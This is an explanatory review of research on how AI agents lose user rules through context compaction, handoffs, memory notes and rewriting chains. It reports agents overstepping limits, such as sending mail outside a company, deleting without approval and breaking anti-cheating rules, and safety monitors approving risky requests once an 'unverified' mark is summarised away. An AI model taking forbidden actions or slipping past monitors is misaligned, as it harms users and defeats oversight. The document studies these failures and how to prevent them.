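The summarising prompt comes at the end of the history, so a rule in the first message is the furthest from it. Halving the session improved retention most for early rules, which moved much closer to the prompt, and hardly at all for late rules, which barely moved. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to distance from the prompt. Earlier research on finding facts in long texts found instead that models did best with material at either end. The difference is unfortunate for users, who tend to state their rules at the start.

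Summaries are more likely to keep a rule that is repeated or emphasised, up to a point. In chats that gpt-oss-120b summarised, retention rose quickly as the number of mentions increased from one to ten, and levelled off at about 30 mentions. In tool-use sessions with Anthropic's prompt, the same model kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, and adding "This is an important constraint" instead raised it to 22.0%. Using both phrases raised it only slightly further, to 24.1%.

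Some rules are phrased as statements of fact, and a summariser that treats them as background information may shorten or drop them, even if it is prompted to keep every constraint. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, give the example of a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, which also forbids a whole class of prescriptions. They wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to recognise them as constraints. It recognised all of the commands but only 62% of the statements of fact. About half of the 564 safety sentences they took from American drug labels were statements of fact.

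### When a missing rule leads to a violation

A lost rule does no harm until the agent has an opportunity to break it. Chen's June 2026 benchmark creates that opportunity in each session. The agent receives a rule, works through a series of harmless tasks, and then gets a request it cannot complete without breaking the rule. For example, one rule forbids sending email outside the company, and the request is to forward a contract to an outside lawyer.

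None of the seven models broke any of the nine rules when the whole session was in context. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model broke a rule after compaction, and the percentage when it had never received the rule.

| Model | Never had the rule | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 |
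| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 |

Chen argues from DeepSeek's result that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, perhaps because the summary makes the forbidden task look like ordinary pending work. This is plausible, but each figure comes from only 27 runs. DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 runs when it was compacted and in 10 when it was never stated, a difference that could be chance. The low figures for Gemini and GLM are better established, and the earlier swap test suggests that GLM's low figure comes from its good summaries.

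Across the five models whose summaries a judge assessed, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary dropped it and in none where the summary kept it. These figures include runs in which someone had planted text to interfere with the summary. In a separate check of 81 ordinary compactions, the rates were 40% and zero. An agent whose summary has dropped a rule therefore behaves roughly like one that never had it, and still acts acceptably more than half the time.

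Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model would not follow by default. For five company rules, violations rose by an average of 50 points, with the largest increase, 67, for a rule that all email must be in English. For four general safety rules, the average increase was only 6 points, and there was no increase for the rules against disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off security logs. Models tend to follow general safety rules anyway, so the smaller increase does not show that summarisers take more care over them. A test that covers only these rules would miss most of the effect.

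Chen also varied the length limit on the summary. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, since Yue's instruction was itself longer, but the result shows what happens when a developer cuts summaries as far as possible to save money.

### Good scores with missing rules

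In October 2026, Salle and colleagues published tests on longer and more realistic tasks, with partly reassuring results. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each take in about a million tokens, did about as well with early compaction as with late, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting.

The older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive to early compaction. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, it scored 0.38 when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. Newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more training in continuing from them, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

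In ProgramBench, the first message to the agents contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Some models' summaries repeated many more of these rules than others did.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
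| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary of a run to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth, as later summaries built on earlier ones. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of models. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 only five, so most of the late summaries come from models that drop more rules.

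The missing rules did not clearly lead to more cheating. Salle and colleagues took the runs in which agents had broken no rule before the first compaction, and followed each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had dropped it (23 violations) and in 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it (3 violations). The two samples differed greatly in size, and the difference in rates could be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the internet rule. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, but in ten of these it had broken a rule before any compaction.

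In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept. This difference could also be due to chance, and agents still violated almost a fifth of the constraints that were in their summaries.

These results are compatible with Chen's much higher rates. Immediately after compaction, Chen's agents received a request to break the rule, whereas a ProgramBench agent can work for hours without needing to go online. The danger of losing a rule depends on how often the work gives the agent a chance to break it. In an inbox clean-up, for example, every message the agent looks at gives it a chance to delete something without permission.

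### Why the retention rates differ

Another result shows how much the rates depend on the test. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested 20 instruction files that programmers had written for coding agents, instead of testing sessions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress the files to half their length, using the prompt from Claude Code's compaction command. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word. The model kept 53% of these rules after one round and 10% after five.

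The model lost half the rules while removing half the text, which suggests that it gave rules little or no priority. In a similar test on 50 files, cutting off the second half of the text kept 50% of the rules. After five rounds only about 3% of the original text remained, so keeping 10% of the rules is better than it looks. Zerhoudi and colleagues also trimmed any output that was too long to the limit before counting its rules, which lowered the results somewhat. The paper's main results put retention after one round between 45% and 53% for four models, but its limitations section gives 19–42%.

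| Test | What the model had to shorten | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rules planted in sessions | 100,000 or 220,000 tokens, with one rule in the first message | 17% on average |
| Rules from GitHub issues | About 104,000 tokens of coding work | 28.6% at best |
| Company and safety rules | A session, cut to between 15 and 300 words | 23% to 88% |
| Instruction files | A file, cut to half its length | 53% |
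| ProgramBench, first summary | At least 160,000 tokens of coding work | About 69% |
| SWE-chat | Real coding sessions of varying length | 81% |

The amount of compression explains some of the differences, but not the ranking. The instruction files lost only half their length, but kept a smaller share of their rules than the first ProgramBench summaries, which condensed far longer histories.

The choice of summariser probably matters more. With the same ProgramBench tasks and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 83% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. Small open models wrote most of the summaries of planted rules, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code.

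What counts as a constraint also differs between the tests. More than a third of the constraints in SWE-chat described features, which summaries nearly always mention. Without those constraints, retention falls from 81% to about 74%. Many of the planted rules, by contrast, were unrelated to the surrounding work. When a session is about fixing a web server, leaving a preference for metric units out of the summary is more excusable than leaving out a limit on which files the agent may change.

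None of the averages is therefore a good estimate for a particular agent. The closest evidence for an agent like Yue's, with a single early rule and a large mailbox, is the inbox experiment, where a quarter of the summaries kept the rule. That figure is for gpt-oss-120b, and a stronger summariser could do much better.

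## What changes when one agent hands work to another?

After compaction, the same agent continues the same job, whereas a handoff gives the work to a different agent. The new agent may also have a different job, such as carrying out a plan that another agent has reviewed. The handoff text has to make clear which earlier decisions still bind the new agent, because it usually can't check the original conversation.

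### Why systems split work between agents

Agents hand work to other agents mainly to save room in their context windows. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to start a subagent, a second agent with a single task, when a side job would fill the main conversation with search results or files that nobody will need again. The subagent reads this material in its own context window and returns only a final message. Several subagents can also work at once with different permissions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a research subagent that can read files but not change them.

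A subagent does not see the conversation behind its task. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, passes on only a prompt, so Anthropic tells developers to include in that prompt any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent will need. The exception is what Anthropic calls a fork, a subagent that starts from the current conversation.

Some systems also let the orchestrator attach documents. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checked proofs in which the orchestrator can attach a style guide or a list of statements known to be false, though it still has to choose the right attachments. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, points out that a prompt is flexible and easy for people to read, but that nothing in its form forces the orchestrator to specify the task correctly.

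### A rule can survive as a mere remark

A handoff can mention a rule in a way that leads the next agent to treat it as optional. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Sending it outside the company requires a security review, and a reviewing agent correctly notices that the approval is missing. But the handoff describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that there is no approval and asks to send the summary anyway.

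The handoff still mentions approval, but the rule has lost its binding force, which is its power to rule out an action until somebody meets a condition. Sun and colleagues call such an unmet condition a blocker and describe it with four fields. The table applies these fields to their example and to Yue's inbox.

| Field | Vendor summary | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send | Do not delete |
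| Prerequisite | Approval from the security review | Yue's go-ahead |
| Responsible authority | Whoever can grant that approval | Yue |
| Fallback | Request approval | List the suggested deletions |

A note such as "Yue wants to approve deletions" includes the required approval and who gives it, but the next agent has to infer that it must stop and wait. An agent in a hurry might instead infer that Yue will approve the deletions later.

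### How handoffs weakened correct findings

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a second step wrote a handoff, and an executor chose from a list of actions. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and any notes about deadlines, but not the company's policy. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode, so a failure to notice it could not explain what happened later.

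The researchers varied how the second step wrote the handoff. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off, or left out information needed to act on it.

| What happened in the handoff | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| It passed on the blocker in full | 0% | 0% |
| It left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
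| It went through repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| It repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| It put a plan ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| It cited a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| It compressed the text but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs, but leaving approval to the next agent ("ownership deferral" in the paper) led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because compression mostly removes information, whereas a deferring handoff can give the agent doing the task a reason to go ahead. In one example, an old memory note came to look like permission, and nobody in particular was responsible for checking it.

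These percentages do not show how often ordinary handoffs fail. The tasks were synthetic, and Sun and colleagues prescribed each way of rewriting the blocker. The repeated compression was also simulated, since a model wrote all the stages in one response. The executor was instructed to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as non-binding, so if it followed its instructions, it would go ahead whenever the handoff had turned the blocker into a caveat.

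Damaged handoffs occurred with all the models, but how often they had serious consequences varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested with and without extended reasoning, accounted for about 80% of all forbidden actions. GPT-5.4-mini took none, although 22.7% of the blockers in its episodes were deactivated.

### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues next tested which of the four fields an executor needs. For the same tasks, they produced handoffs with missing information, then added it back one field at a time.

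| Information added to the handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Telling the executor which approval was missing made little difference, but telling it to stop eliminated the forbidden actions. This is strong evidence that a handoff can mention a rule without keeping it binding, at least for an executor with these instructions.

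A second test used 64 fixed handoffs and two executors, giving 128 runs per repair. Restoring all four fields raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%, and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. When the repair left out the stop status, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. All these repairs copied the correct information from the original record, so a working system would need to have kept that record, or at least those four fields.

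The alternative is to leave the handoff as it is and change what the executor does before acting. A mild prompt to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A strict version of the prompt cut them to zero, as did showing the executor the result of a permission lookup. The same 95.3% of handoffs were still damaged.

A company that looked only at the final action would conclude its handoffs worked. The damage would matter if another agent read the same text without making the check, for example while planning the next stage or auditing the last one. Sun and colleagues did not test such later readers, so the size of this risk is unknown.

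The researchers measured the damage partly from status fields filled in by the same model that wrote the handoff. Five other models then judged 240 of the handoffs without information about how each text had been produced. Their majority verdict matched the original measure in 93% of cases on whether the blocker still worked, but in only 65% on whether the handoff still identified the responsible authority.

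### When the word "unverified" disappears

A handoff can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. Suppose an email in Yue's inbox had said she was happy for the clean-up to go ahead. An agent might pass this on as an unconfirmed report, and the next summary might shorten it to "clean-up authorised". Nobody has added a false statement, but the reader no longer knows that the claim needs checking.

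In *Silence Is Endorsement* (September 2026), Hu measured how this affects safety monitors, models that approve or refuse another agent's actions. The test included 40 requests that would be acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. Each came with a note on whether anyone had authorised it. The table shows the percentage of these risky requests that five of the 11 monitors each approved.

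| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim without the mark | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |

Once the mark was gone, the monitors treated an unverified claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B ignored the mark even when it was present. The word "authorized" raised its approvals from 4% to 99%, even with "unverified" next to it. Most of the monitors were small models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

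Ordinary summarising removed the mark even without an attacker. In 60 summaries, models presented the authorisation as fact 10–13% of the time. In notes for long-term memory, they did so 36–90% of the time, depending on the model. Hu then put a summariser and a memory step in front of three monitors, and added 16 safe requests that the monitors should always approve.

| Monitor | Risky requests approved, mark intact | Risky, after summary and memory | Safe requests approved, mark intact | Safe, after summary and memory |
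|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

The mark had kept risky approvals low partly by making the monitors refuse more requests of every kind. It appeared on safe and risky requests alike, so it could not help a monitor tell them apart. An ideal monitor would have ignored the mark on requests that needed no authorisation, but Qwen2.5-14B refused everything. Hu concludes that the mark made the monitors more cautious without improving their judgement. This describes Qwen2.5-14B well, but the other two monitors approved far more safe requests than risky ones while the mark was present, and the gap narrowed once it was gone.

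Better wording had mixed results. A better summariser preserved the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but risky approvals fell only from 58% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53% to 43% for Qwen2.5-14B. The summaries tended to present the authorisation as the main point and mention the lack of verification at the end, where it was no longer clear what was unverified. An explicit instruction to reject unverified claims worked for these two monitors, but it made a smaller Qwen model more vulnerable and made Llama refuse many legitimate requests.

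### When a memory gains authority

Who made a claim can matter as much as whether anyone has checked it. Agents with long-term memory turn past sessions into short notes for later use, a step called consolidation. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of a note that reads "The user lives in Seattle". An agent may update the user's profile if the user said this, but should ask first if it came from somebody else's report. The note can look the same in both cases, and the paper calls this loss of the claim's source "authority collapse".

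They wrote 350 pairs of session histories, with the same claim in both histories of a pair. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, which avoided the error only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

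The figure of 48 out of 49 shows that the problem is widespread, but it is a poor measure of how often errors occur, because a single error in 350 histories was enough to count. On average, the models gave a claim too much authority in 17.8% of cases, kept it with its proper status in 8.2%, and left it out in 74%. When the instructions required them to keep the claim, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. A further instruction to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it lowered the rate to 9.9%.

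Zhan and colleagues also gave agents notes that omitted the source of a claim and asked them to do a task that depended on it. The agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% where the user had, so they were evidently acting on the claim alone. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate, correct label for the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%, while agents still completed 53.9% of the authorised tasks.

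Those labels came from the researchers, so a final test had a model assign them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and used the notes, and Qwen3.7-Max labelled them. The agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them. The labels followed a simple policy that only the user's own statements could authorise an action. A real company would need a more detailed policy, since some tools, such as an approval system, exist to grant permission.

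### What an orchestrator forgets to pass on

Instructions also lose meaning in the other direction, when an orchestrator briefs its subagents. The orchestrator has information about the whole task and must work out what each subagent is missing. Yu, Wang and colleagues built a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments for *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (May 2026). Each agent could access only the systems its job required. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

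Strong models often performed more than 80% of the individual roles correctly, but a task fails if any role in it fails, so the lower overall score does not by itself prove that handoffs were at fault. The recorded sessions are better evidence, because they show that agents sometimes asked a colleague to update an article without including its text, or to work on code without naming the branch. The agent that maintained the company's help articles had the worst record among the operational roles, largely because it often came last, and it did considerably better when it went first.

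*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, June 2026, later updated) tests only the briefing step. Each of its 110 scenarios has two to six roles and a shuffled list of 7 to 13 pieces of information. A model must give each role exactly the pieces it needs, once by listing them and once by writing the prompts. One piece, such as a tip on formatting prompts, is a distractor that is useful to the orchestrator but not to any subagent.

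The 33 models got every role in a scenario right only 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 reached 32.0% and 31.4%. The errors fell into several types:

- **Missing background.** Models left out background that several roles shared. Depending on how the roles fitted together, they omitted it in 12–39% of cases for roles that did the work, and in 17–45% for those that reviewed it.
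- **Instructions for the wrong role.** In one arrangement, one pair of subagents wrote a plan and another pair wrote the solution. Models sent the instructions about each pair's file to the wrong subagents about a quarter of the time.
- **Information a role should not have.** A subagent writing code could receive the private tests meant for its reviewer, and then write code that merely passed them.
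- **Instructions in the wrong place.** Some models put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself, where the subagent would find it only after it no longer needed it.

These results measure how well models divide up information, but not how the subagents then perform. Sun, Ren and colleagues scored the prompts without running the subagents, and counted a single extra or missing piece of information as a failure. Extra information is often harmless, and including a constraint where it isn't needed may even be sensible. Telling every subagent about Yue's approval rule would add only a few words, and she could lose her inbox if one prompt left it out. Missing information is therefore the more worrying error for anyone trying to preserve a user's intent.

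### Guesses that become part of the task

An orchestrator can also add things the user never said. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, November 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with an orchestrator that sent each search to a subagent. The questions were about simple facts, such as when several books came out. Half of the question sets covered facts the models could have learned in training, and the other half covered more recent ones. The figures are average accuracy across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

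| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation lowered accuracy even though each subagent had a fresh allowance of searches, which allowed more searching in total. The worst case was GPT-5 on recent economic growth figures, where its accuracy fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

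This happened partly because orchestrators rewrote the questions. In one case, the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, and GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015. Each agent responded reasonably to the text it had, but the result did not answer the user's question.

The details a model adds when it delegates are often helpful. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether an older title was a book, film or song, it was right 93% of the time, which could help a subagent find the right work. For recent titles, it was right only 6% of the time. It kept adding details even when it had no relevant memory to draw on, and the subagent couldn't tell which details came from the user. An orchestrator could avoid this ambiguity by quoting the user's request and labelling its own guesses.

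Information was also lost when subagents reported back. They did not always mention that a website had blocked them, so an orchestrator might send another subagent to the same site. When a site refused access, single agents got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate. In other cases, the orchestrator rejected a correct answer. One subagent reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and overruled it.

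Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report blocked pages. On the recent growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. Better reporting can evidently help, but the orchestrator also has to use the reports well.

### When delegation still pays

Delegation did improve some results in the same study. Qwen3-30B, which performed poorly on its own, did better in six of eight tests when it had to delegate, by up to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the launch years of older products rose from 73% to 89%. Both results fit Tran and Kiela's point that a model that handles a long context badly may do better with a short, well-chosen message. Each question covered at most five items, so the study was probably a poor test of how much delegation helps with work too large for a single context window.

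Delegation works best for jobs that require a lot of reading but need only a short briefing and return a short result, such as going through a mailbox. A subagent with read-only access could have read Yue's mail and returned a list of suggested deletions. The messages would have filled the subagent's context window instead of the one containing her instruction, and the main conversation might never have grown long enough for compaction. Since the subagent could not have deleted anything, only the agent with permission to delete would have needed to receive the approval rule intact.

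## Does the loss grow with every step?

One handoff or summary may lose little, but an agent that works for days can go through dozens. If every step kept 95% of the content that reached it, only 36% would be left after 20 steps. Real chains do not always follow this pattern, because readers fill gaps with what they expect, and the next reader cannot tell what was added from what was original. Psychologists studied this long before language models existed.

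### Serial reproduction and iterated learning

Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering* described a laboratory version of the telephone game, which he called serial reproduction. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The stories usually became shorter, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones.

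Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed such chains mathematically in 2007. In their model, called iterated learning, each learner sees a message from the previous learner, infers what it means, and writes a new message for the next. A learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each meaning before reading anything, and uses the message to update this to a posterior. If each learner picks a meaning at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior, so the beliefs at the end of a long chain depend on the prior and no longer on the first message.

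Suppose a message can mean either "ask first" or "go ahead". Learners expect "ask first" with probability 0.2, and each message reflects its writer's meaning 90% of the time. A learner who reads "ask first" gives that meaning a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

and one who reads "go ahead" still gives "ask first" a probability of 0.03. If the original author means "ask first", the first learner adopts that meaning with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 63%. After n learners, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ.

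| Learners so far | "Ask first" survives | "Go ahead" survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 91% |
| 2 | 43% | 86% |
| 3 | 32% | 83% |
| 5 | 23% | 81% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |

The middle column stops falling because eventually as many chains gain "ask first" as lose it. After many steps, about 20 of every 100 chains hold "ask first". At the next step, about 7.5 of those 20 lose it and about 7.5 of the other 80 pick it up by mistake. The 20% that remain don't show that the author's instruction survived, since learners who had never received a message would hold "ask first" just as often.

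"Go ahead" seems to survive much better, but mostly because learners would have assumed it anyway. An AI agent's default behaviour is the equivalent of the learners' prior assumption.

The convergence result requires learners to choose a meaning at random. If each learner instead adopts the likelier meaning, "ask first" survives in 90%, 82% and 76% of chains after one, two and three learners, and eventually in 50%. But if learners expected "ask first" less than 10% of the time, they would treat every "ask first" message as a mistake, and the rule would vanish at the first step. Language models fall between learners that choose at random and learners that always adopt the likelier meaning. They choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likeliest one.

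### Attractors in chains of rewriting

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, adapted Bartlett's design to six now-outdated models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Each text went through 50 rewritings. The model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

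They were looking for attractors, values that a property drifts towards wherever it starts. To find them, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, the property approaches I ÷ (1 − s) as more chains are run, and it does so faster the closer s is to zero. For example, with invented figures of I = 60 words and s = 0.4, a 200-word text would be 140 words long after the first chain and a 50-word text would be 80, and both would eventually settle at 100.

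Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, a weak condition that only requires differences between texts to shrink. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell almost to zero. Among the tasks, continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. The direction of drift also varied by model, with GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and GPT-4o-mini making them longer.

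The result of one step may not predict the results of later steps. When models wrote versions inspired by a text, Mistral-7B's were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's after nine. But none of the four properties measures whether a text keeps its meaning. For example, an instruction could change from "ask" to "act" and keep the same length and tone.

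### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured meaning more directly. They had small models translate English texts of 100–200 words into another language and back 100 times. One article, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, it described a bus being fined $50,000. After 100, it described an explosion and a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a large rock. The number 50,000 survived throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

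Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version by the share of its claims that the original supported. This measure detects distortions and additions, but a version that only leaves things out can still score well. The table shows the average rate of decline for news articles.

| Language in between | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
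| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates are useful only for comparing chains, because a score that starts at 1 cannot fall by 0.038 in each of 100 rounds. Accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. With Mistral, Vietnamese did worse than Chinese even though it uses Latin letters, and Mohamed and colleagues had expected languages that share a script with English to do better. Their other explanation, that the models had seen less of some languages in training, fits better.

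Chains that combined languages and models deteriorated quickly. When each round went through both French and Thai, with either model translating at each step, the original supported 6.3% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after 100. With Chinese and German added, the figures were 5.4% and 4%. Mohamed and colleagues think the longer chain probably deteriorated faster because it had more steps. Ten rounds of it contain 50 translations, compared with 30 for the shorter chain. Both chains levelled off because few supported claims remained.

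The loss also depended on how random the model's output was. In a test on 30 articles that Llama translated through French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady when the temperature was almost zero, but it kept falling at a temperature of 1. A nearly deterministic translator probably soon reaches a version that comes back from French unchanged, so further rounds change nothing. The near-zero chain stopped degrading even though the paper calls degradation inevitable, but this test used only French, the language that caused the least trouble. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more than a plain request to translate.

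### Asking for accuracy

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate societies, provides a cleaner test of the prompt's effect. It repeats an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message, one after another, "as accurately as possible". The replication compares this original prompt with one that omits the phrase and one that asks for as much inaccuracy as possible. GPT-3.5 ran 100 chains with each prompt.

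Without the phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster, with a reported coefficient of 0.011. The paper's description implies that this is the extra similarity lost per step. If so, the difference would be roughly 0.15 by the end of the chain, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The paper also reports no statistically significant difference between leaving the phrase out and asking for inaccuracy (a coefficient of 0.044, p = 0.079). This is weak evidence that the two prompts have the same effect, because this estimate is about ten times less precise than the first.

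The request for accuracy is a flaw in the audit, because it hides how messages drift when nobody asks for care. For anyone building a pipeline, it looks like an easy improvement, though it may not work for every task. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies in summaries of scientific papers, the conclusions became broader. An agent relaying a message can simply copy it, but a summariser has to leave something out, so it has more room to go wrong.

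### Twenty edits to one document

Researchers ran most of these chains only to see what would happen to the texts. The DELEGATE-52 benchmark is closer to office work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested what happens to a document when a user gives a model one editing job after another. Laban also led the study of instructions split across several messages.

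The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It uses round-trip tests, so every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file for each category of expense, and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, and in each session the model sees only the current files and that session's instruction.

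A program written for each field compares the content of the final document with the original. In a recipe, reordering the ingredients or writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table shows the average score out of 100 for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
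| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed some large differences. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

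Problems that hardly mattered in one edit grew over many edits. In a separate test on documents of different lengths, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Removing irrelevant files from the model's input raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 after 20.

### A few large errors

Individual runs mostly went well until a large failure, although the averages suggest that documents degrade gradually. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score dropped by at least 10 points. These failures caused more than 80% of the total loss for every model. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included at least one. Finding no errors in the first few edits therefore gives a user limited reason to trust the rest.

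The errors of stronger models are also harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, but 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. People may notice that a ledger has become shorter but are less likely to notice a changed amount.

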